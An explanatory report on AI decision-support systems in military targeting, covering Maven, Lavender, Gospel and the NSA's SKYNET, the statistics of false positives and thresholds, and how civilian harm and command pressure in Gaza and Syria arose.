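# Over-identification of Threats and Pressure on Human Operators in AI-Assisted Targeting

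## How AI-assisted targeting works and where people decide

AI-assisted targeting is the use of artificial intelligence to help armed forces find, choose and attack targets. Software analyses surveillance data, such as satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications, and marks people, vehicles or buildings that may be worth attacking. A person then approves or rejects these recommendations. Such software is usually called an AI decision-support system. Armed forces have had decision-support software since the 1970s, but the early versions followed decision trees that people wrote by hand (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Current systems learn patterns from large amounts of data. The best known are the US military's Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the war against Iran that began in February 2026, and Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which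 Israeli forces used in Gaza.

A *flag* is the system's mark on a person, vehicle or place as a possible threat or target. Many systems compute a score and flag whatever scores above a chosen level, the *threshold*. Someone has to choose the threshold, and lowering it brings in more real targets but also more mistakes. A *false positive* is a flag on someone or something that is not a lawful target. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine so much that one follows its wrong advice or misses what it fails to report. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve the system's recommendation before anyone uses force.

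### The targeting cycle

Military doctrine describes targeting as a cycle. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute condense US, NATO and Australian doctrine into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice, the phases overlap and work can return to an earlier phase. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), which draws on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes who does this work at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East.

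Targeting begins when a commander asks for options in a particular scenario, a step that is still human work. Blanchard and Bruun regard AI support for setting goals as more an aspiration than a reality, though wargames that use AI may shape those goals indirectly.

An intelligence directorate then builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. AI is used most at this stage. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search satellite pictures and drone feeds, and Maven draws a yellow box on the user's screen around whatever they find. Other software combines radar, video and intercepted signals on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The explainer relies in part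 on the reporter Katrina Manson's history of the project. A system may also score people by how closely their habits match those of existing suspects, and may rank the resulting list by importance. Analysts are supposed to validate the labels. According to The New York Times (2026), intelligence officers are also supposed to verify dated targeting data against newer satellite imagery.

The next steps turn the list of targets into orders. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of each strike, planners convert the database into a war plan, and an operations staff writes the orders that send units out. Maven can propose and rank aircraft or other assets for a strike, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel, and the user picks one. AI is also used for work related to the lawyer's step. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from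 the London defence institute RUSI, lists estimates of collateral damage among the tasks that AI tools perform or assist, and the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites reports that the Pentagon has used AI in Iran to evaluate whether strikes would be legal. According to Defense One, US policy still requires humans to select every target.

During the mission, AI can track a target and update its location. Blanchard and Bruun cite the Israeli system "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly uses mobile-phone data to alert operators when a person already on the list arrives at a particular place. In Maven, an operator can order the strike from the same interface that displayed the yellow box, then watch the result through drones or other sensors. Software then helps assess the damage. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven can review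 damage reports and generate a new target list within minutes.

People therefore decide at many points, of which the approval just before a strike is the most visible. By the time an officer looks at a proposed target, other people have already chosen what the model should detect, which data to feed it and where to set the threshold. A system that prioritises targets also influences which of them the officer sees at all. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) argues that a human at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control, and that focusing on that person draws attention away from the earlier stages.

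### Detecting, inferring and deciding

A yellow box around an object means only that a model has detected something that looks like a vehicle. Before a strike, someone must decide whether the object is there and what it is, whether it belongs to or serves the enemy, and whether the law permits attacking it now. Claims about a targeting system's "accuracy" are often unclear about which of these judgements they refer to.

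Detection is the easiest to test, since a person can compare the label with the image, but it is still hard to do well. The Brennan Center cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Manson described an earlier episode in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Practised drone screeners could distinguish a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, though the difference might be only three pixels. Microsoft, one of the companies supplying the algorithms, found such subclasses too difficult and settled for two labels, people and vehicles. The military had wanted to tell men, women and children apart, which a "person" label cannot do even when it is correct.

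Inferring that something is hostile takes evidence from outside the image. A mobile missile launcher can be judged hostile almost from the type of object alone. A man's civilian clothes don't show whether he is hostile, so the inference has to rest on indirect signs, such as whom he phones and how often he moves house. A high score then means that he resembles people the military already suspects. That resemblance can be a useful lead for an analyst, but it is weaker evidence than a sighting of him firing a rocket, and a map can mark both with identical dots.

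Whether a strike is lawful depends on the surroundings as well as the target. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and it forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A system may correctly detect a man and infer that he commands a rocket unit, but the strike may still be unlawful because he is asleep in a crowded apartment block. Targeting data can also be out of date. The American missile that hit a school in Minab, Iran, struck the intended coordinates, but the targeting data still classed the building as a military site, according to preliminary findings reported by The New York Times.

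### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these weapons from decision-support systems by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system harms the civilian only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

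Bode describes an intermediate arrangement as a human *on* the loop, in which the machine can detect and fire by itself while a supervisor can veto its actions, perhaps only for a limited time. The same equipment can move between categories, so its category depends as much on how a unit configures and commands it as on what the manufacturer built. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it alone.

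Decision support carries its own risks. Wood and colleagues argue that worries about narrowly constrained autonomous weapons are mostly about reliability, whereas software that nominates targets also lets people offload the moral choice of who might live or die. The person who approves the targets is the only safeguard in such a system. That safeguard is real if the person checks the evidence and sometimes refuses, but if they approve targets in a few seconds and almost never refuse, the system is close to autonomous fire in practice, even though its legal form is unchanged.

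### Maven, Lavender and Gospel

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, which includes algorithms for recognising targets. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that combines the output of these algorithms with data from many other sources in one interface. According to Manson, the algorithms improved markedly when the United States began helping Ukraine find Russian equipment in 2022. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using the platform needed about 20 people to match the output of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000.

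Maven has since spread quickly, from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March, the deputy defence secretary ordered the military to make it a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the budget. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

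Lavender starts from records about people, whereas Maven grew out of finding objects in pictures. According to Wood and colleagues, Lavender combines phone and messaging patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, ranks people by that score, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence personnel.

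Gospel uses drone footage, intercepted communications and data on the movements of groups to propose buildings, tunnels, bridges and other infrastructure as targets. Israel says that a human operator must approve every strike, and has played down the software as little more than a spreadsheet.

### What language models do in Maven

A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions and summarise documents. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring one, Anthropic's Claude, onto classified networks. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that such models help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action, and that they can look for patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. According to Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media (2026), capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day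 before language models to 5,000 with them.

Published accounts differ on whether Claude itself proposed targets in Iran. According to The Decoder's summary, The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Responsible Statecraft repeats the claim but relies on the same Post report, so it is not independent support. The New York Times wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One likewise describes Claude as an interface that links Maven's other modules, several of which predate large language models.

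These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Post's claim concerns Maven with Claude inside it, while the other two concern Claude's own part. American officials used the phrase "points of interest" for the locations they passed to Ukraine in 2022. Manson explains that it meant "everything short of a target", because Washington did not want to count as a direct participant in the war. In one case, Ukrainian forces hit a missile launcher 18 minutes after receiving such a point. A location with coordinates and a priority serves as a proposed target, whatever its label. It is not publicly known whether the language model chose or ranked any entries itself or only passed along what other models had produced.

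Claude no longer has this role. After Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That month a senior official told reporters that Maven had moved to other models months earlier and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The same uncertainty about what a language model contributes to a target list applies to these replacements.

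### Too many flags, too little time, more violence

Critics of these systems argue that software built to look for threats will flag many people and places that are not lawful targets, and will do so too fast for reviewers to catch the mistakes. Approval would then become "a mere formality", in the words of Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes. The critics say that false flags and rushed review will together increase violence, through more strikes and more civilian deaths in a war, and possibly through false alarms that draw states into a wider war.

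Each step can fail separately. A system that flags too many threats does limited damage if reviewers have the time and authority to reject most of them. Hurried review matters less if nearly all the flags are correct. Even incorrect flags and hasty approval won't necessarily raise the total number of strikes if a munitions shortage or a political decision already limits how many an air force carries out.

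AI-assisted targeting also has defenders. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, believed that American forces had long been able to hit almost anything but often lacked the intelligence to know what they were hitting, and that better information would spare civilians. CSIS goes further and maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. It supports this with figures on speed and staffing, but gives none on how often the resulting targets were wrong.

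## Why a system that looks for threats flags too many

A targeting system can flag thousands of civilians even when its software works exactly as intended. This happens partly because real targets are usually a small minority of the people under surveillance, and armed forces tend to fear missing an enemy more than raising a false alarm. The other causes are the system's training data and how rarely its developers find out about its mistakes.

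### How fear of a miss lowers the threshold

Suppose a system estimates the probability *p* that each person is a fighter. The threshold for flagging someone depends on how bad the people who set it consider each kind of mistake. Let C_FP be how bad they consider flagging a civilian (a false positive), and C_FN how bad they consider missing a fighter (a false negative).

If the system flags the person, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves him alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

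p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Solving for p gives the threshold that minimises the total cost:

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing an enemy and wrongly flagging someone are treated as equally bad, the system flags anyone with at least a 50 percent probability of being a fighter. If a miss counts as nine times worse than a wrong flag, that threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. The system then flags everyone who scores exactly 10 percent, although nine in ten of them are not fighters. This is the correct result given how the two mistakes were weighted. If a wrong flag counted as nine times worse than a miss, the threshold would be 90 percent.

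Engineers make the same choice in civilian software. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025), an article on privacy and data mining, contrasts spam filters with searches for terrorists. A spam filter should let some junk through, because blocking a wanted message is the worse mistake. A program that looks for very rare and very dangerous people has to avoid misses, so it will also flag innocent people. The article adds that a second step must narrow the list, since nearly everyone on a list of 200,000 terrorism suspects would be innocent.

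The harm done by a wrong flag depends on what happens after it. If an analyst looks at the evidence for ten minutes and discards the name, a wrong flag wastes ten minutes, and a 10 percent threshold may be sensible. If the flag leads almost directly to a strike, the error results in the death of a civilian and perhaps his family. A threshold chosen for the first use is far too low for the second, but the software does not force anyone to raise it when the use changes.

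### Few fighters among many people

The next step is to count the flags. Suppose a system scores one million people, of whom 3 percent are fighters, and treat every fighter as a lawful target for simplicity. That 3 percent is the *base rate*, the share of real targets among everyone the system examines. The system catches 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else:

- Correct flags: 30,000 × 0.90 = 27,000
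- Wrong flags: 970,000 × 0.05 = 48,500

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 27,000 out of 75,500, or 36 percent. Nearly two out of three flagged people are not fighters. Civilians outnumber fighters by 32 to one in this population, so wrongly flagging a small share of civilians produces more flags than correctly flagging most of the fighters.

If the system wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others, the wrong flags would drop to 9,700 and precision would rise sharply, to 74 percent. More than a quarter of the people on the list would still be there by mistake.

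Precision also depends on where the system is used, even if the software stays the same. If half of what the system examined were hostile, the original rates of 90 and 5 percent would give a precision of 95 percent. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how American planners apply a version of this argument to a war at sea. Once civilian ships have had time to leave a section of ocean, most of what remains is presumably the enemy, so commanders could accept algorithms that detect only that something is there. The calculation is sound if the civilian ships have left. In a city, where most people are civilians and many cannot leave, most of the same algorithm's flags would be wrong.

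### What "90 percent accurate" can mean

The system in the example could be described as 90 percent accurate because it catches 90 percent of fighters. A commander might reasonably take this to mean that 90 percent of the people on the list are fighters, when only 36 percent are.

Accuracy can also mean the share of all decisions that are right. By this measure the system scores about 95 percent, because it correctly does not flag 921,500 civilians. A system that never flagged anyone would score 97 percent, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system identifies targets when targets are rare.

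To make nine out of ten flags correct while catching 90 percent of the fighters, the system could wrongly flag at most 3,000 of the 970,000 others, or about 0.3 percent. Anyone who quotes an accuracy figure for a targeting system should say how many real targets it misses, how many other people or objects it flags, and how common real targets were in the test. Published figures rarely include all three.

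### Phone use, contacts and travel

A system that scores people relies on *proxies*, measurable traits that tend to go with membership of an armed group. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used them in an experiment called SKYNET to look for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan. *SKYNET courier detection via machine learning*, an NSA presentation leaked by Edward Snowden, describes the aim as finding "different people using phones in similar ways" among about 55 million phones. One proxy was travel, because couriers travelled more than typical phone users.

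Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), which dates the slides to 2012, reports that the system apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas for his work. Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, warns that a targeting system could treat a shared school or a mutual acquaintance as a link to the enemy. Her example is hypothetical, but such errors would fall on people whose jobs, families or neighbourhoods bring them close to fighters, such as reporters, drivers, doctors, shopkeepers and cousins.

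Collecting more indicators does not necessarily help. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, the mathematician Marco Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that checks 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each indicator. The odds of an innocent person matching 15 indicators named in advance are about one in 30 decillion, but the system counts *any* 15 of the 1,000. An innocent person matches five by chance on average, and about 0.02 percent of innocent people match at least 15. In a city with a million innocent people, that produces about 226 false alerts.

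A person's chance of being falsely flagged depends heavily on how they live. If someone's work or address doubles their expected number of chance matches from five to ten, they have about an 8 percent chance of reaching 15, some 370 times the average person's risk. Doubling the number of indicators while keeping the threshold at 15 would raise the risk for the whole city in the same way and produce about 83,000 false alerts.

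Pollanen concludes that beyond a certain scale no change of threshold can prevent failure. By his strict standard, a system is unreliable once it is likely to flag even one innocent person. In his example, raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 would reduce the expected number of false alerts from 226 to less than one, but the system would then miss every real target with fewer than 20 matches. His calculation does not include missed targets, because everyone in his imagined city is innocent.

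### Learning from seven couriers

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and confirmed members of a secret organisation are scarce. The NSA had phones belonging to seven known couriers. Its analysts trained the classifier on the phones of six couriers and on phones drawn at random from the Pakistani population, then tested whether it could find the seventh courier. They repeated this, leaving out a different courier each time. They assumed the 100,000 random phones belonged to innocent people, which is reasonable when couriers are so rare.

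The first method measured how close each phone's behaviour was to the couriers' average. To catch half the couriers, it had to flag at least 20 percent of the other phones. A second method, a "random forest" that combines many decision trees, reduced this to 0.18 percent. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate dropped to 0.008 percent.

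These rates are very low, but they apply to 55 million phones. A rate of 0.18 percent would produce about 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008 percent about 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers (an invented number, since nobody outside the agency knows the real one), the better classifier would find 500 of them and wrongly flag about 4,400 other people, so its precision would be about 10 percent.

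The test was also weak, because missing three or four couriers out of seven is compatible with a true miss rate of 20 percent or of 80 percent. With so few examples, a classifier may learn to rely on a trait the couriers shared only by coincidence. The extra phone numbers did little to guard against this, because the analysts kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns, which would reinforce whatever the classifier had already learned about travel.

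The random phones created a further problem because, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the agency showed the algorithm all the normal patterns before asking it to find the missing courier among them. A classifier will tend to clear people who were labelled innocent in its training data more reliably than people who were not in that data. Privacy International reports that Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the agency's method "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in the training.

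Of the 100 phones that SKYNET's final version ranked highest, six were phones the NSA had already singled out for surveillance, about 46 times as many as chance would produce. That makes the ranking useful to an analyst looking for leads, but it doesn't show who owned the other 94 phones. The slides also don't show that anyone used the scores to choose whom to kill, and Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* notes that what happened to the results is unknown. The headline of Privacy International's page suggests that the program may have killed thousands of innocent people, which goes well beyond this evidence.

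Image labels are easier to get, but they are not always good. Manson told The Wire China that Project Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the pictures out of boredom. Several contractors followed, with mixed success. The agency that now oversees part of Maven has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

### Conditions unlike the training data

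A classifier learns what targets look like from its training data, and its accuracy can fall sharply when targets look different. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When testers switched to a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right only about 25 percent of the time.

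Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Simpson as saying of the system, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time." He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should stop pursuing such software. He gave no sample size and did not say whether the system missed real missiles or flagged ones that weren't there, so the test is better evidence that the system was overconfident than that it flagged too many threats.

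Overconfidence matters because the threshold formula works only if the scores are true probabilities. In the conditions of Simpson's test, even a 90 percent threshold would not have been cautious, because the program's confidence scores no longer had much to do with whether it was right.

Scores can be too high even when targets look the same as they did in training. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, a common way to deal with a shortage of examples. A score of 90 percent then means that a person's pattern is nine times as common among fighters as among civilians. If 3 percent of the population are fighters, the odds that a random person is a fighter are 3 to 97. Multiplying by nine gives odds of 27 to 97 for a person who scores 90 percent, or a probability of 22 percent. Developers can correct for this if they know the share of fighters in the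 population, but in a war they can usually only estimate it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argues that neither the operators nor the software can be relied on to notice such failures as they happen. The history of Maven partly supports this. When its algorithms failed in Ukraine, users noticed that tanks were going unrecognised and requested new training data. They would find it much harder to notice if the system began labelling ordinary cars as military vehicles slightly more often.

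### Maven's results against human analysts

The published figures on Maven vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into its first combat trials in the Middle East in December 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong in Somalia, where it arrived the same month.

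The same software could produce both figures. If a video shows 100 vehicles and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 90 rocks and shadows as vehicles, it has found 80 percent of the vehicles, and 53 percent of its detections are wrong.

The Somalia figure is the clearest measured case of over-flagging in Maven. The algorithm assessed each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and it was "picking up everything", as Manson put it in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The analysts soon stopped using it but returned to it after a specialist helped them adjust it, and during a live raid it marked someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. A detector that is wrong more often than right can still find something important if people have time to dismiss the false alarms.

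Maven's later problems were mostly failures to recognise objects. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms trained in the desert dropped to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the green landscape of the Philippines. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent, and the software could not distinguish a working tank from one with its turret blown off. The scores recovered after the Americans collected satellite images of Russian tanks and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms.

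The most specific figures comparing Maven with people are from Bloomberg in 2024, as relayed by Nordot. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with roughly 60 percent for Maven. The soldiers were clearly better at recognizing tanks, but the figures don't show which would raise more false alarms, because they don't include how often either mistook something else for a tank. Manson says that Maven's developers struggled to compare the two because they had no baseline for human performance. The developers also argued that the comparison was unfair, because an algorithm can search far more territory than people can and leave them to check what it finds.

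More recent accounts describe progress without giving rates. In the summer of 2025, developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson said in 2026 that accuracy at sea was still "not where anyone would want it to be", and that ocean spray on a boat's single camera could disrupt tracking. ExecutiveGov reported that a division commander in the US Army's Ivy Sting exercises said target-recognition software did well on single targets, but tests with several at once were still to come. The Air Force program failed in 2021 partly because it faced several targets at once.

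### The van at Barisha

A detector can also work correctly and still contribute to an attack on the wrong people. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack.

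Barakat Ahmad Barakat was in the van with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. Helicopter fire hit the van, and hit the men again after they fled. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right hand.

The US military denied harming civilians. Its spokesman said that the van had accelerated towards a helicopter after warning shots, and that the men had then run towards the compound without raising their hands. The military took this as "hostile intent" and classed the men as enemy combatants. According to NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020), it also acknowledged that the men had not opened fire and that it had found no evidence of weapons.

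NPR later sued for the military's confidential report on the incident. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) found that the warning shots landed only 15 to 20 metres ahead of the van on an unlit road. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which suggested the van was carrying explosives, but military investigators could not establish what the explosions were. They never contacted Barakat. Central Command opened a second review, which was almost finished when NPR published *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). Shabibi writes that the Pentagon never released the results.

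The algorithm correctly detected a vehicle on the road. People then judged it to be a threat from its position, its direction and its driver's reaction to gunfire. A developer assessing the algorithm would count the detection of the van as a success. If Barakat's account is right, the detection was also a false positive for targeting purposes, because it marked people who were not lawful targets.

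It is hard to say how much difference Maven made. The van was driving towards American troops, who might have noticed it a moment later and reacted in the same way. A retired general who had helped lead the war against the Islamic State told NPR that the troops were justified in protecting themselves from an approaching driver whose intentions they didn't know, and that the driver's reaction was also understandable. Soldiers make this kind of mistake without AI too. Thomas Gregory of the University of Auckland reviewed hundreds of incident reports about Iraqi civilians targeted by US forces, and found that in most cases soldiers had mistaken innocent behaviour for hostile intent. At Barisha, the algorithm gave the soldiers one more vehicle to judge, in the dark and during a raid.

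### Old records and missing corrections

Stale data can turn even a correct match into a wrong flag. A phone changes hands, a man leaves a militia, or a military building becomes a school, as in Minab. The software may find the right phone or building but rely on an outdated record of who uses it. A higher threshold does little to prevent these errors, because the match itself is correct.

Such errors persist if nobody reports them. In the Barisha case, the military classed the dead men as combatants, so its records contained no mistake to learn from. Suppose forces strike 100 people flagged by a system with a precision of 36 percent. Sixty-four of the targets are not fighters. If reviewers recognise only ten of these mistakes and count the other 54 dead as enemies, the records will list 90 correct strikes out of 100. A commander who consults them will see no reason to raise the threshold.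 If developers train the next version on these records, its training data will include 54 civilians labelled as fighters.

No published evidence shows whether developers have taken this second step and retrained Maven or a similar system on the results of strikes. The first step doesn't require retraining, only that a military investigate its own strikes as it investigated the one at Barisha.

### Fewer flags, more misses

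Over-flagging is not inherent in AI. Anyone who controls the threshold can raise it, as officers using Lavender could in Gaza, and get fewer flags but more misses. The NSA's analysts wrote in their slides that they could keep false alarms rare "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

The table uses the same population of one million, including 30,000 fighters. The first row shows the original system. The other rows show what different remedies might do, using invented but plausible rates.

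| Change | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 27,000 | 48,500 | 36% | 3,000 |
| Higher threshold (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 18,000 | 4,850 | 79% | 12,000 |
| Better data or model (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% | 3,000 |
| Original system plus a check that keeps 90% of correct flags and removes 90% of wrong ones | 24,300 | 4,850 | 83% | 5,700 |

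Raising the threshold removes nine-tenths of the wrong flags, but the system then misses four times as many fighters. A commander who expects those fighters to kill his soldiers will be reluctant to raise it. Better data avoids the trade-off but takes time to collect, as the Americans found in Ukraine.

The last row is the best argument for a low threshold. Flagging widely and then checking carefully gives the highest precision in the table and misses fewer than half as many fighters as the higher threshold does. But the check has to draw on different evidence. An analyst who looks only at the phone records that produced the score will see the same suspicious pattern as the software and will probably approve the same mistakes. The check also has to cover all 75,500 flags, which would take more than 12,500 hours at ten minutes each.

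## How commanders set the threshold in Gaza

The fullest public account of people adjusting a targeting system's threshold during a war comes from Gaza, which Israel began bombing after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Much of it rests on two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its partner Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community about the Gospel and the bombing it supported. *‘Lavender’*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), reports what six intelligence officers who served in the war said about Lavender. The site named none of these people, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject their central claims.

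### What Lavender and the Gospel take in

Lavender learns from records of people the military already considers members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. This method works from a few confirmed cases and a large unlabelled population, much as the NSA did with its seven couriers.

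A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, which the NZ Herald republished, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. They said a person's score could rise if he moved frequently, often changed his phone number, was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or appeared in Hamas files.

War makes a new address or phone number much less informative. By late 2023 about 1.7 million people in Gaza had left their homes, and one of Abraham's sources said Palestinians were constantly changing, lending and losing phones. Unless the developers corrected for this, many civilians' scores would have gone up, and the system would have flagged more of them even at a fixed threshold.

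The training labels were also loose. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the "Hamas operatives" in its training data included civil defence workers. The source said this would make the system more likely to select people who communicate the way civilians do.

The Gospel, or *Habsora* in Hebrew, combines the results of hundreds of algorithms, according to the Post. One of them searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. The system produces coordinates, which an analyst is supposed to vet before a senior officer adds them to the *target bank*, the military's stock of targets ready for attack. The Gospel also recommends the homes of suspected militants, according to +972 Magazine's sources, so wrongly identifying someone as a militant can lead the system to recommend their home as a target.

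### What the figures rest on

Four of Abraham's six sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. A senior officer whom he calls B. said that this was the system's peak and that the total kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". Being on the list did not mean that Israel had attacked someone. The IDF denied that such a kill list existed.

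The error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence personnel reviewed a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and concluded that it had identified 90 percent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. Since everyone in the sample had already been flagged, the 90 percent figure measures precision, and the check could not show how many militants Lavender missed.

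If 10 percent of 37,000 flags were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who were not militants. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone means the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people.

There is also reason to doubt that the 90 percent figure held at the peak. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine. If 90 percent of Lavender's 37,000 flags were right, it had found 33,300 militants, more than all of Hamas by that estimate. Some would have been members of Islamic Jihad, but Lavender would still have had to find the great majority of both groups. It seems more likely that precision was lower by then, or that reviewers were counting flags on people with looser ties to Hamas as correct. According to Abraham, the check tested for "affiliation with Hamas", a wider category than membership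 of its armed wing.

The claim that target production rose from 50 a year to 100 a day comes from a 2023 interview with Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, in the Israeli outlet Ynet. He was comparing the 11-day operation of May 2021, when a new system was running at full capacity, with slow earlier years. In the 2014 war, before the Gospel was operational, Israel struck at least 5,266 targets in 51 days, or about 103 a day. So the military could already attack at that rate, but it couldn't keep finding worthwhile targets. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that after three weeks of such strikes in 2014, the air force had no targets of military value left. In 2023 the IDF reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about 430 a day.

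### Pressure for more targets

The military ran short of targets in 2023 too. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells a newspaper account of a cabinet discussion about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi said the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu reportedly replied that he didn't care about targets and told Halevi to bring down buildings. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that the Gospel later refilled the target bank, which let the bombing continue without a break.

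B., who used the software, told Abraham that superiors shouted at his unit to bring them more targets, and that on a day without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Another source, who worked in the military's targeting division, told +972 Magazine that staff felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated.

A commander who wants 200 names a day in effect sets the threshold at the score of the 200th person on the list, instead of weighing the risk of flagging civilians against the risk of missing militants. Once the air force has attacked those people, the next 200 have lower scores, so the threshold falls each day without anyone deciding that killing a civilian has become more acceptable.

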